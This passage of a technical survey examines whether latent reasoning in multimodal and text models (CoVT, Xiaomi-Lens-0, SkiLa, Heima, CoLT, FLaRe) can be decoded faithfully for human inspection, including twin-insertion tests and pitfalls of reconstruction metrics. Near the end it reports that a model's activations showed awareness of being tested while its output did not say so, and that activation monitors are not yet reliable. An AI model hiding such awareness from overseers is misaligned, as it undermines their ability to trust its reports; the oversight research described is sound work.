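$$\hat D_i = \text{softmax}\big(T_i F_i^{\top}\big), \qquad \hat D = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} \hat D_i$$

At every position in the photo, the decoder takes the dot product of the latent and the feature vector. The softmax then makes the values positive and scales them to add up to one across the photo, so the map shows relative depth, not depth in metres. Training compares the average of the four maps with DepthAnything's estimate.

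For example, a picture of two identical cups on a table in front of a wall could be divided into four patches, with two numbers per feature vector. Higher values in the depth map mean nearer surfaces.

| Patch | Features | Map from latent A, (1, 0) | Map from latent B, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | (2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Right cup | (2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Table | (1, 1) | 0.15 | 0.22 |
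| Wall | (0, 2) | 0.05 | 0.61 |

For latent A, the dot products are 2, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 18.5. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the map.

The latent controls which features count as near. Latent A puts the cups in front, latent B puts the wall in front, and a latent of (0, 0) would give a flat map of 0.25. The positions of those features come from the image. The two cups have the same features, so no latent could place one in front of the other.

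Suppose a second picture shows wall in the first two patches, table in the third and a cup in the fourth. Latent A, unchanged, gives 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61, which again correctly puts the cup in front. An inspector who saw both maps might conclude that the model had located the cup in each picture, although the latent was the same for both.

Real latents have more freedom than this. The version of DepthAnything's encoder in CoVT has 1,024 numbers per position, and two patches of a photo rarely match exactly. But the encoder's features come from a model trained to estimate depth, so they already contain much of the depth information, and a latent may only need to extract it. A sharp depth map is therefore weak evidence that the latents themselves hold the layout of the scene.

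The decoder produces edge maps in almost the same way. Each edge latent serves as a $1 \times 1$ convolution kernel, so the decoder again takes its dot product with the features at every position. It then averages the four results and applies a sigmoid, which maps each value independently to the range from 0 to 1.

The DINO latents are decoded without using the image. A projection layer expands them to the shape of DINOv2's features, and training reduces the squared distance between the two. They are the only CoVT latents that a person can't view, because they decode to a grid of feature vectors.

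*Gen-VCoT* (2026), which proposes generating images as reasoning steps, describes CoVT's latents as opaque vectors that "cannot be directly visualized or interpreted". Qin and colleagues present the option to visualize them as an advantage of the system. Both descriptions are defensible, because most of the latents can be turned into pictures, but only with an expert's features of the original photo. Decoding also requires the experts themselves and projection layers with about a billion parameters, on top of the model's seven billion. The model doesn't need any of these to answer questions, so nobody sees the maps in normal use.

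### Training CoVT

The loss adds one term for each kind of latent to the usual text loss, $L_{\text{ce}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \gamma\,(\lambda_{\text{seg}} L_{\text{seg}} + \lambda_{\text{depth}} L_{\text{depth}} + \lambda_{\text{edge}} L_{\text{edge}} + \lambda_{\text{dino}} L_{\text{dino}})$$

Qin and colleagues set all the weights to 1. Except for the DINO latents, the method uses no oracle latents. Training compares the decoded map with the expert's map and passes the error back through the decoder to the latent, so any latent that produces the right map is acceptable. Qin and colleagues also tried training the latents to match the experts' features directly. With depth latents alone, this lowered the score on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, from 78.7% to 77.0%.

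Training has four stages, which differ in how the researchers arrange the data:

1. In the comprehension stage, the visual latents come directly after the image, so that the model learns what they mean.
2. In the generation stage, the researchers reword the questions and answers so that the model has to produce the latents.
3. In the reasoning stage, the latents are part of the model's thinking, before the answer.
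4. In the efficient reasoning stage, the program randomly leaves out some kinds of latent, so that the model doesn't depend on a fixed pattern.

Mirage and ILVR both have a final training stage without the visual loss terms. Qin and colleagues don't describe such a stage and give the same loss for all of training, so their latents should still be decodable at the end. Skipping the first two stages lowered the CV-Bench score from 80.0% to 78.2%, but raised the score on MMVP, a test of easily missed visual details, from 58.7% to 60.7%.

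### How much the latents help

With 16 latents, CoVT scored 80.0% on CV-Bench, 5.5 points more than the original Qwen2.5-VL. On the benchmark's depth subtask, the score rose from 72.8% to 86.8%. To find out where the gains came from, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the same data once without latents and once with 16 ordinary tokens that had no visual targets.

| Model | CV-Bench | BLINK | RealWorldQA | V* | HRBench 4K |
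|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL | 74.5% | 55.7% | 68.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no latents | 76.6% | 55.5% | 70.7% | 77.5% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 16 empty tokens | 75.7% | 56.0% | 70.3% | 77.5% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 16 visual latents | 80.0% | 56.0% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for 2.1 points of the 5.5-point gain on CV-Bench, and the visual latents add the other 3.4. They add a similar amount on HRBench, which uses high-resolution photos. On BLINK, a broad test of visual perception, they do no better than empty tokens, and on V* the difference is one question out of 191.

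The empty tokens make it unlikely that CoVT's gains on CV-Bench come only from having more positions to compute with, but they don't show whether the answer depends on what the latents contain. The visual loss terms also change the language model's weights, which could improve its perception even if it doesn't use the latents afterwards. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) tested whether the contents matter by replacing CoVT's depth latents. A later section covers the results.

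The depth subtask is harder to interpret because the training data includes 5,000 questions about relative depth, and Qin and colleagues don't give separate depth scores for the two controls. Segmentation latents alone, whose targets contain no depth information, raised the depth score to 80.8%, more than half of the full gain, while depth latents alone raised it to 83.2%. The kind of latent made a bigger difference when the researchers built CoVT on an older model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B. Depth latents raised that model's depth score from 61.8% to 71.0%, while segmentation latents lowered it slightly, to 60.7%.

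More latents don't always improve results. Adding the four edge latents raised the depth score by another 2.4 points but lowered the score for judging distances by 2.0. With 32 segmentation latents instead of eight, the overall CV-Bench score fell to 73.9%, lower than the score from fine-tuning without latents. Using DINO latents alone gave 71.3%, below the original model's score.

### Xiaomi-Lens-0: a mask for each region in the reasoning

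CoVT describes the whole photo before it answers. The model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report*, from October 2026, decodes masks for particular regions as its reasoning refers to them. To count the people in two boats, for example, it locates the people in each boat and adds the two counts. Each time it refers to a region, it writes box coordinates and then a special mask token, whose hidden state is the visual latent. The token is always the same, but its hidden state depends on the image, the question and the text so far, so it can represent a different region each time.

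The decoder again relies on a dot product. It projects the $k$-th latent to a query $q_k$ and compares this with a feature vector $f_p$ for each patch $p$ of the image:

$$z_{k,p} = \frac{q_k^{\top} f_p}{\sqrt{d_m}}$$

Here $d_m$ is the length of both vectors. Two more layers enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image, and a sigmoid turns the result into a mask. The patch features come from the model's own vision encoder, so the system needs no separate expert like SAM. But the decoder still receives side information, and the outline of a region depends largely on the image features.

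In Xiaomi-Lens-0, the mask is only an output. The report says that "no crops or region features are fed back to the language model", whereas some other systems crop the region they have found and give it to the model as a new, enlarged image. The text that follows the mask depends on the original image and the tokens written so far, so a mask that covers the wrong boat can't itself cause a wrong count.

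The latent has hardly more influence on later text than the mask does. Mirage feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, but Xiaomi-Lens-0 feeds back the ordinary vector for the mask token, which is the same for every region. Attention gives later positions access to what the lower layers computed at that position, but not to the last layer's output, which the decoder uses. Replacing that output with the latent for another region would change the mask, but it could affect the text only through the choice of a single token.

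Although a mask doesn't become input for the later text, it can still be informative because the lower layers that helped produce it also contribute to that text. An inspector can compare the mask with the box coordinates, which do become input. But a correct mask over each person in the boats wouldn't prove that the model used those regions to count.

The masks are accurate on standard tests where the model outlines an object from a description. Across eight of these tests, the overlap between predicted and true masks averaged 81.4%, compared with 78.6% for the next-best model. The masks are less reliable when the description is indirect. On a new benchmark from the same team, overlap was 71.4% for instructions that named the kind of object and 54.7% for those that described only the object's function or purpose.

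Xiaomi-Lens-0 also answers questions better than Qwen3.5, the model it builds on. Its accuracy on CountQA, a counting test, is 50.6%, compared with 43.8% for Qwen3.5. Most of the improvement probably comes from the training data and the boxes. On three general perception tests, training with boxes but no mask loss added between 2.3 and 5.8 points, and the mask loss added another 0.2 to 1.4. The mask loss could produce this extra gain even if the model doesn't use the masks when it answers, because it also changes the vision encoder and the language model during training. Leaving out the reasoning examples with masks changed scores for locating and outlining objects by less than one point. The team didn't measure the effect on other tasks, so this experiment can't show whether the intermediate latents improve answers.

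### Sketch-in-Latents: features without a picture

*Sketch-in-Latents* describes SkiLa, which feeds its latents back in as input, as Mirage does, so they do take part in the reasoning. Its training data has 101,000 examples with sketches between steps of text. The researchers left out 3D data and sketches that seemed too complex for the model to learn.

During training, the SigLIP2 image encoder turns each sketch into 729 patch vectors. A small projector converts these to the language model's format, and average pooling reduces them to 27 target vectors, each averaging about 27 patches. The alignment loss uses the squared distance between the generated latents and these targets, and is added to the text loss with a weight of 0.5.

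Under this objective, called "latent visual semantics reconstruction", the model reconstructs a set of feature vectors. No part of training turns a latent into pixels.

The projector and the language model learn from the same loss, so training can reduce it by improving the latents or by making the targets easier to predict, for instance by making them more alike. A low loss alone therefore doesn't show that the latents describe the sketch in any detail.

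SkiLa's latents can't be rendered for a person because the system has no decoder, and the researchers discard the encoder and projector after training. By the definition used here, the latents are unconstrained, even though the alignment loss keeps them close to image features until training ends. Someone could train a decoder later, but the averaging has already removed much of the fine detail. A simpler option would be to keep the encoder and projector, encode several candidate sketches, and see which is closest to the latents. That could help choose between known possibilities, such as two routes through a maze, but it wouldn't reveal a sketch that wasn't among the candidates.

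SkiLa raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on V* from 78.5% to 84.3%, and on a shorter version of MME-RealWorld, a test with detailed real-world photos, from 44.3% to 54.1%. A control trained on the same data without latents scored 69.1% and 47.5%. But the paper also describes this control as lacking the reasoning steps, so the comparison may reflect the effects of both the latents and the written thoughts. A version with latents and no written thoughts scored 79.6% and 50.2%, beating the control on both tests. On V*, though, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the control's score well below the original model's, and this version beat the original by only 1.1 points.

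Results also depended on which encoder produced the targets. SigLIP2 targets gave 54.1% on the shortened MME-RealWorld, compared with 50.6% for targets from Qwen2.5-VL's own encoder, even though the model was already trained to use that encoder's features. Targets that improve answers may not be the easiest for a decoder to use.

An inspector can read only the text around SkiLa's latents. In one example, the model generates a block of latents and then writes that "the zoomed-in view" shows four white pillows on a bed. The inspector has no such view to check, and the model could have written the same sentence from the original photo.

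## How are latents decoded into text?

With SkiLa, an inspector can read only the words around the latents, but other systems turn the latents themselves into words. These systems usually start from written reasoning, which is easier to collect than helper images, and compress each written step into one or a few vectors. They then train a decoder to reproduce the original text from those vectors.

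### Heima: a decoder added afterwards

An early example is Heima, which Shen, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* (2025). Its training data pairs each image and question with three pieces of text: a summary of the plan, a caption for the image, and the reasoning itself. The researchers first fine-tune a multimodal model on the full text. They then replace the summary, the caption and the reasoning, one at a time in that order, with a single special token each. The finished model generates these three "thinking tokens" and then its answer. Shen and colleagues report that this can cut the number of generated tokens to 6% of the original, with similar or better accuracy.

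The decoder reads the model's final hidden state at the summary token's position. This state varies with the image and the question, whereas the token itself is the same for every question and so contains nothing to decode. Each stage has its own decoder, a separate language model. Its prompt contains the question and a request to explain the thinking step, with the hidden state inserted where the thinking token would be. The decoder learns to reproduce that stage's original text.

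Heima freezes the main model while training the decoders, and the main model's training does not reward readable hidden states. Under the definition used here, Heima's latents are therefore unconstrained, even though a decoder for them exists.

The decoders receive the question along with the hidden states, but not the image. In one published example, the question asks for a car's brand and the badges that show it. The caption decoder describes a modern sports car "with a black exterior", and the reasoning decoder identifies a BMW badge. Shen and colleagues take such details as evidence that the hidden states contain visual information, which is reasonable because the question mentions neither the colour nor the brand. The decoded summary, a plan to look at logos and colours, is weaker evidence because a language model could write it from the question alone. To test whether the details come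 from the hidden state, one could keep the question but insert the hidden state from a photo of a red Ferrari. If the decoders still described a black BMW, the details would be coming from their training.

As in Xiaomi-Lens-0, the hidden state that the decoder reads does not become the next input, so it can affect later text only through the choice of a single token.

The ICML 2026 version of *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* adds a theoretical analysis of what the compression loses. It concludes that the model keeps its reasoning ability if the tokens retain a non-trivial amount of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. This condition concerns only the amount of information, so an inspector can't use it to determine which facts from the written reasoning the tokens have kept.

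### CoLT: a decoder that shapes the latents

A decoder can also influence the latents during training. SIM-CoT, a system for text-only models, uses an auxiliary decoder to supervise each latent step. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) credit this decoder with preventing collapse and making the latents easier to interpret. Their own system applies a similar idea to questions about images.

CoLT generates as few as three latents before its answer and, like Mirage, feeds each one back in as the next input. During training, a smaller language model from the same family acts as the decoder. It receives a latent $h_k$ and has to write the next step of the original reasoning, $r_{k+1}$:

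$$L_{\text{fwd}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_{t} \log P_D\big(r_{k+1,t} \mid r_{k+1,<t},\, h_k\big)$$

Here $r_{k+1,t}$ is the $t$-th token of that step. This is the usual text loss, applied to the decoder. The error passes back through the decoder to the latent, so the main model learns to generate latents that the decoder can turn into text. The decoder receives neither the image nor the question.

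Each latent except the last decodes into the following step. With three latents, the first should decode into step two and the second into step three. The third, which comes immediately before the answer, has no text to decode into because the sum stops at $K-1$. Step one comes from $h_0$, presumably the hidden state just before the first latent.

CoLT has two other training terms besides the usual loss on the answer. The backward term trains the decoder so that, after it reads an earlier written step, its final hidden state points in the same direction as the latent $h_k$. The formula stops the training signal from reaching $h_k$, so this term directly changes only the decoder and can affect the latents only through it, although Hu and colleagues say that it anchors the latents to the meaning of the text. The internal term trains a small network to predict each latent from the one before,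 which encourages the sequence of latents to develop in a regular way.

Hu and colleagues report that CoLT outperformed SIM-CoT and latent methods that need helper images on eight benchmarks. It ran about ten times faster than written reasoning. They discard the decoder after training, so anyone who wanted to inspect the latents would have to keep a copy. That decoder should still work on the final model's latents, because the forward loss stays in place throughout the training they describe. The loss rewards a latent for containing the next written step, but nothing in the training requires the answer to depend on that content.

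### Render-of-Thought: written reasoning as a picture

*Render-of-Thought* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from written reasoning but turns it into an image. A program renders the steps as a single line of black text on white, 32 pixels high and as wide as the text requires. A vision encoder divides the image into patches from left to right, and its features for these patches become the oracle latents.

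The first training stage freezes the language model and the vision encoder and trains only a small projection head, which converts the language model's hidden states into vectors close to the oracle latents. The alignment loss is the squared distance between these vectors and the oracle latents. The second stage freezes the head and fine-tunes the language model to produce the right answer, without an alignment loss. At test time, the system needs neither the printed text nor the encoder. It generates 32 latents for grade-school problems, or 64 for the harder MATH benchmark, and then answers.

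The paper calls the resulting reasoning "explicit and traceable" and lists analyzability as one of the method's main advantages. The researchers analyze the latents with heatmaps of their values, a matrix showing how similar they are to each other, and summary statistics. These analyses can reveal patterns, such as the later latents in a sequence becoming nearly identical, but they don't show which equation the model has just solved.

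Someone could probably recover text from the oracle latents. Vision-language models can read printed words, so the encoder's features must retain much of the wording. The latents that the model generates itself may be harder to decode, because the second stage doesn't require them to stay close to those features. Wang and colleagues argue that the frozen head keeps them meaningful, but the head will turn any hidden state into some vector, and the loss doesn't penalize vectors that correspond to no readable text. The number of latents is also a problem, because a longer solution makes a wider picture with more patches in the first stage, whereas the finished model generates the same number of latents for every problem in a benchmark. In *CALR*, Wei and colleagues decoded the latents of a continuous system of this kind and recovered no chain of reasoning.

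The first stage improves the answers. On an augmented version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 37.8% with both stages and 24.8% without the first. The same model scored 26.2% when trained to answer directly and 81.2% when trained to write out its reasoning. These scores don't show whether the latents are readable, because learning from pictures of text can help a model even if its latents can no longer be decoded into text.

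*Render-of-Thought* uses pictures partly because they can hold a lot of text in few vectors. *ImgCoT* (2026) gives another reason to avoid text as a target. Latents that have to reproduce a written argument must store its word choice and syntax, which leaves less room for the structure of the reasoning. This suggests that making latents easier to read could make them less useful for solving problems.

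### FLaRe: hidden equations

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, October 2026) reduces this drawback by removing most of the wording. It presents FLaRe, a system for arithmetic word problems. FLaRe works only with text, so its latent thoughts are not visual, but the study is still relevant because it tests both conditions for faithful inspection on the same examples.

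In one of its problems, Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and the task is to find how old he will be in three years. The written solution contains only the equations 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. An encoder compresses these into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the equations from the vectors alone. In one comparison, the decoder reproduced 98.5% of new solutions exactly when they consisted of equations, but only 43.8% when the same steps were written in sentences. The decoder can also write full sentences, but it needs the question as an additional input.

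When the system is in use, it has no written solution to encode, so a second model must produce the vectors from the question. It uses flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into a target. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar z$ the encoded solution, training places the model at points along the straight line between them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

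The model learns to predict $\bar z - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the solution. At test time it starts from fresh noise and moves in the predicted direction, normally in 20 steps. The same model then writes its answer from the question and the finished thought. The decoder is separate from this process, like the Sketch Decoder in Latent Sketchpad.

A second round of training uses 100,000 new questions that have answers but no written solutions. The model generates eight thoughts for each question, and those that decode to the right answer become new targets. Training also adjusts the model to generate thoughts that lead to correct answers. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 59.1%.

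A more exact code did not necessarily lead to more accurate answers. In an earlier version, increasing the number of vectors from eight to 32 raised the rate of exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4% but lowered answer accuracy from 47.1% to 25.4%. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model must generate every additional detail in the code from the question. Across 66 encoder–decoder pairs, reconstruction had almost no correlation (−0.12) with the share of generated thoughts that decoded to the right answer.

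### Reading the intermediate values

To test readability, the researchers decoded each thought and checked whether every intermediate result of the reference solution appeared in the right order. For FLaRe, this was true of 46% of questions after the first round of training and 49% after the second. Three earlier text-only systems scored lower. CODI and Coconut, which feed continuous vectors back into the model one at a time, scored 39% and 19%. PCCoT, which refines a block of vectors together, scored 8%. A control model that had learned to answer without reasoning scored 3.8% when the researchers read its hidden states at six inserted pauses.

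FLaRe was the only system with a trained decoder. For the others, Ouali and colleagues applied the language model's own output layer to each latent and took the most likely token. CODI's vectors might contain more than this method reveals, so the gap between 49% and 39% reflects both the latents and the methods used to decode them. However, FLaRe's decoded text had to contain complete values, while a match on the first token was enough for the other systems.

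The decoder can also make a thought look clearer than it is. It writes one token at a time, so it can turn an imprecise vector into a tidy series of equations. After the second round of training, 62.6% of thoughts decoded to the right answer, but the model itself answered correctly only 59.1% of the time. In Latent Sketchpad, valid drawings were similarly more common than correct lists of moves.

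### The twin test

To test whether the answer depends on the thought, the researchers made a "twin" of each suitable question by changing one number. They kept only twins whose new answer appeared nowhere in the original solution, which left 824 pairs. In the twin of Ann's question, she is 8, so the equations become 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. The researchers ran the model on the twin, saved its thought, and inserted it while the model answered the original question. An answer of 19 matches the inserted thought, while 21 matches the original question.

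| System | Follows the twin's thought | Gives neither answer | Keeps the original answer | Follows, when the model can solve both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe, first round | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second round | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 62.3% |
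| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |

The first column understates how much the models use their thoughts, because a model that can't solve the twin often produces a wrong thought for it. When FLaRe gave neither answer, it had almost always failed the twin question on its own. The last column avoids this problem by counting only pairs where the model solves both questions without insertion. The written reasoning has an advantage in the other columns, because the researchers inserted correct steps instead of the model's own.

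The second round of training made FLaRe more accurate but less dependent on its thoughts. Its score in the last column fell from 91.4% to 76.1%. Inserting a thought from an unrelated question also reduced accuracy less after the second round. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.1% to 21.6%, compared with a fall from 55.3% to 5.9% after the first round. Training for correct answers can evidently teach a model to rely more on the question.

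### Checking the text and the answer together

The last experiment uses the twin pairs where the changed number also changes an intermediate value. The researchers decoded the inserted thought to see whether it showed the twin's values, and checked whether the answer matched the twin's.

| System | Answer follows the twin | Decoded thought shows the twin's values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first round | 44.1% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
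| FLaRe, second round | 44.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |
| CODI | 40.3% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 34.9% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 8.9% | 44.7% | 6.4% |

Being able to read a thought is not enough to predict the answer. With Coconut, the twin's values were readable in 45% of thoughts, more than with CODI or PCCoT, but the answer followed the twin in only 9% of pairs. Someone who read 16 in an inserted thought would usually be wrong to expect the answer 19. CODI's answer followed the twin in 40% of pairs, but in most of those the output layer didn't show the twin's values, so its thoughts affected the answer through content that this method missed. The joint score counts only cases where the text is readable and the answer agrees with it.

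FLaRe has by far the highest joint score, and when its answer followed the twin, the decoded thought showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time. But an inspector starts with the text and wants to know whether the answer follows it. Dividing the joint score by the second column gives the share of readable thoughts that the answer followed, which is about 50% for FLaRe and 65% for CODI. Ouali and colleagues explain that FLaRe's thought for the twin often contains the changed value but has a mistake in a later step. In those cases the answer may still follow the thought, including its mistake. Comparing the answer with the last number in the decoded text, whether or not that number is correct, would test this more directly.

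Even a perfect joint score would leave some doubt about whether the model uses the intermediate steps. The thought also contains the final result, so the model could copy 19 and ignore 16. Researchers could check this by using FLaRe's encoder to encode a deliberately inconsistent solution, such as 8 × 2 = 16 followed by 16 + 3 = 21. An answer of 21 would suggest copying, while 19 would suggest that the model had used the intermediate value.

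The accuracy of FLaRe's decoded text also depends on the number of flow-matching steps used to generate each thought. With one step, the second-round model answered 56.7% of questions correctly, but only 36.6% of its thoughts decoded to the right answer. So for at least 20% of questions, the answer was right but the decoded text was wrong. Increasing the number of steps to 20 raised the accuracy of the decoded text by 26 points, but that of the answers by only 2.4. The model can evidently use a rough thought to answer correctly even when that thought decodes to the wrong text.

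The study's main speed claim is that two steps reach 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. The readability tests used 20 steps, which took 461 milliseconds per question, or 959 with decoding. Writing the reasoning out took 267 milliseconds. Decoding could still make sense for occasional checks, but if people need to read every thought, it is faster to have the model write in words from the start, as the visual system CapImagine does.

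All of these results come from short arithmetic problems, and the tests of readability and dependence used models with about one billion parameters. A researcher could run a visual version of the twin test by inserting latents from a maze with a different safe route, then checking both the decoded drawing and the moves. Visual latents may do worse than FLaRe's equations on this test because a picture is harder to compress into a few exact values.

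### Translating the activity of ordinary models

Researchers are also translating the internal activity of models that reason in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation, a vector from inside the model under study, in words. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both models when the result is close to the original.

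Unlike Heima or CoLT, this method doesn't need written reasoning as a target, so there is no original text to compare the description with. Training also doesn't explicitly reward a description for being readable or faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found the descriptions informative. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

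Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such work a higher priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team has found that translating internal activity into text is tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

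## What does reconstruction quality measure?

Reconstruction fidelity is how closely a decoder's output matches the picture or text that a latent is supposed to encode. For visual latents, the term can refer to three things, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the others.

### Three kinds of fidelity

*Inversion fidelity* is how well the decoder works, independently of the model that solves the maze. To measure it, a researcher computes the features of a real maze drawing with the vision encoder, decodes them, and compares the result with the drawing. *Rendering fidelity* is how well the decoded picture shows what is in the latents that the model generates while it reasons. *Step fidelity* is how closely the decoded picture matches the drawing that the model needed at that point, such as the maze with the correct route so far.

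If the model generates latents for a route into a dead end and the decoder draws that route exactly, rendering fidelity is high but step fidelity is low. If the latents contain no route and the decoder adds the correct one, step fidelity is high but rendering fidelity is low. An inspector mainly needs rendering fidelity, because they want to see what the latents contain, including mistakes. Rendering fidelity is also the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody has a reference picture of what a generated latent contains. Re-encoding the decoded picture and comparing the result with the original latents is a partial check, but it would miss details that barely change the encoder's output, such as a thin line.

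*Latent Sketchpad* reports three measures of picture quality:

| Measure | Input to the decoder | Reference | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Features of real mazes | The same mazes | Inversion fidelity |
| Layout consistency | Generated latents | Start, goal and walls of the input maze | Step fidelity for the layout, with some indirect evidence about rendering |
| Visual success | Generated latents | The same layout with a valid route | Step fidelity for the route |

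SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures $x$ and $y$ by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightness of each picture, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two pictures are light and dark in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

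Programs usually compute SSIM in a small window that moves across the picture and then average the results. A window that is plain white in both pictures scores exactly 1. If 80% of the windows are blank and the rest average 0.5, the overall score is 0.9. A sketch may therefore have a high SSIM despite large errors in the few lines that matter.

In Latent Sketchpad, the SSIM scores don't involve any latents that the model generated. Layout consistency does involve generated latents, but the Vision Head can copy the walls from the input maze. Visual success is the most informative of the three measures because the Vision Head can't copy the route from the input. Even so, the route could just illustrate the moves listed immediately before it.

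### How a poor latent can produce a good picture

A decoder can fill gaps in the latent with content typical of its training data, or take content from side information, such as features of the original photo.

Comparing the output with the correct picture can expose details filled in from expectations, because expectations supply what is typical and will sometimes be wrong. Reliance on side information needs a different check, because side information describes the particular picture, so the output can be right every time even if the latent is empty.

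*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes the difference in terms of information. Under the data-processing inequality, each step in a chain of processing can lose information about the original subject but can't add any. A decoder that receives only the latent can sharpen the picture, but any information about this particular maze has to come from the latent. This limit no longer applies when the decoder also receives side information, which doesn't pass through the latent.

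Both effects appear in feature inversion, where researchers try to rebuild a picture from the internal features of an image-recognition network. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) used a diffusion image generator to rebuild pictures from a deep layer that had lost much of the original detail. Adding short descriptions such as "blue sky" or "snow" clearly improved the results, including the average SSIM. In another test, a description that didn't fit the picture made the result worse. The descriptions acted as side information about the content, while what the generator had learned from its training images determined how the sky or snow looked.

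*Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the right half of a telescope image of a galaxy and reconstructed the whole galaxy with a model that had learned what galaxies look like. The model produced a reasonable right half. The researchers then mapped where the result depended on the data and where it depended on the model's expectations, and found that expectations dominated most of the right side. With a similar map for a decoded sketch, an inspector could see that the walls came from the latent but the route did not.

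### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Researchers who reconstruct what people see from brain scans face the same problem. Their systems use one model to translate brain activity into latent features and another to turn those features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examines two systems that use diffusion models for the second step.

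One of these systems, by Takagi and Nishimoto, produces five pictures for each scan and keeps the one most similar to the photo the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure with scrambled data. For each voxel (a small volume of the brain), they separately shuffled the values across photos, which destroyed the connection between the scans and the photos. The trained system still produced convincing pictures when they kept the best of five.

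They attribute this partly to the photos. The dataset contains about 30,000 brain samples per person, but the photos fall into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test photos resemble the training photos. The translated features tend to stay close to these groups, and the generator turns them into realistic pictures, so after several attempts one may well resemble the target. The selection step also uses the target, so the result reflects a form of side information as well as the generator's learned tendencies. The researchers present the result as example pictures, which show that convincing output can arise without any signal but not how often it does.

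Their other tests don't depend on picking the best picture. With a second dataset, designed to keep the training and test categories separate, the two systems produced realistic but much less accurate pictures, even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape. The researchers also compared the translated features with those of the correct test photo and 8,859 training photos. For the main type of feature that guides the diffusion models, the correct photo was almost never the closest match.

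Easier comparisons can hide such failures. A common test asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the correct picture than to one other picture from the test set. Suppose that a system can always tell $k$ equally common categories apart but has to guess within a category. Its accuracy on a large test set is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\cdot 1.$$

With two categories, this score is 75%. Latent Sketchpad's main test set contains equal numbers of mazes in five sizes, so a decoder that conveyed only the maze's size could score 90% without showing any wall or route correctly.

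Kamitani and Shirakawa, who both worked on the earlier study, measure the strength of such evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a genuine reconstruction passes a test divided by the probability that a spurious one does. In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.06. If the test is to identify the correct picture among 100, the figures might be 90% and 1%, for a ratio of 90. Someone who began with even odds that a reconstruction was genuine should be 51% confident if it passes the first test and 99% confident if it passes the second.

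### A decoder that always draws the average maze

A decoder can score well without information about which route a picture shows. Suppose a test set contains pictures of a single maze with two open routes to the goal. Half of the pictures show one route and half show the other. Each picture has 100 pixels, of which 30 are black wall, 60 are white floor, and five belong to each route. The route shown is black and the other is white.

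The first decoder ignores its latents and always draws the average of all the pictures, with all ten route pixels in mid-grey. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, each of these pixels is wrong by 0.5. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.5^2}{100} = 0.025.$$

The second decoder reads the latents and draws a definite route, which is correct 70% of the time. When the route is wrong, all ten pixels are off by 1, and the error is 0.10. Its average error is $0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.030$, which is higher than the error of the decoder that has no information about the route.

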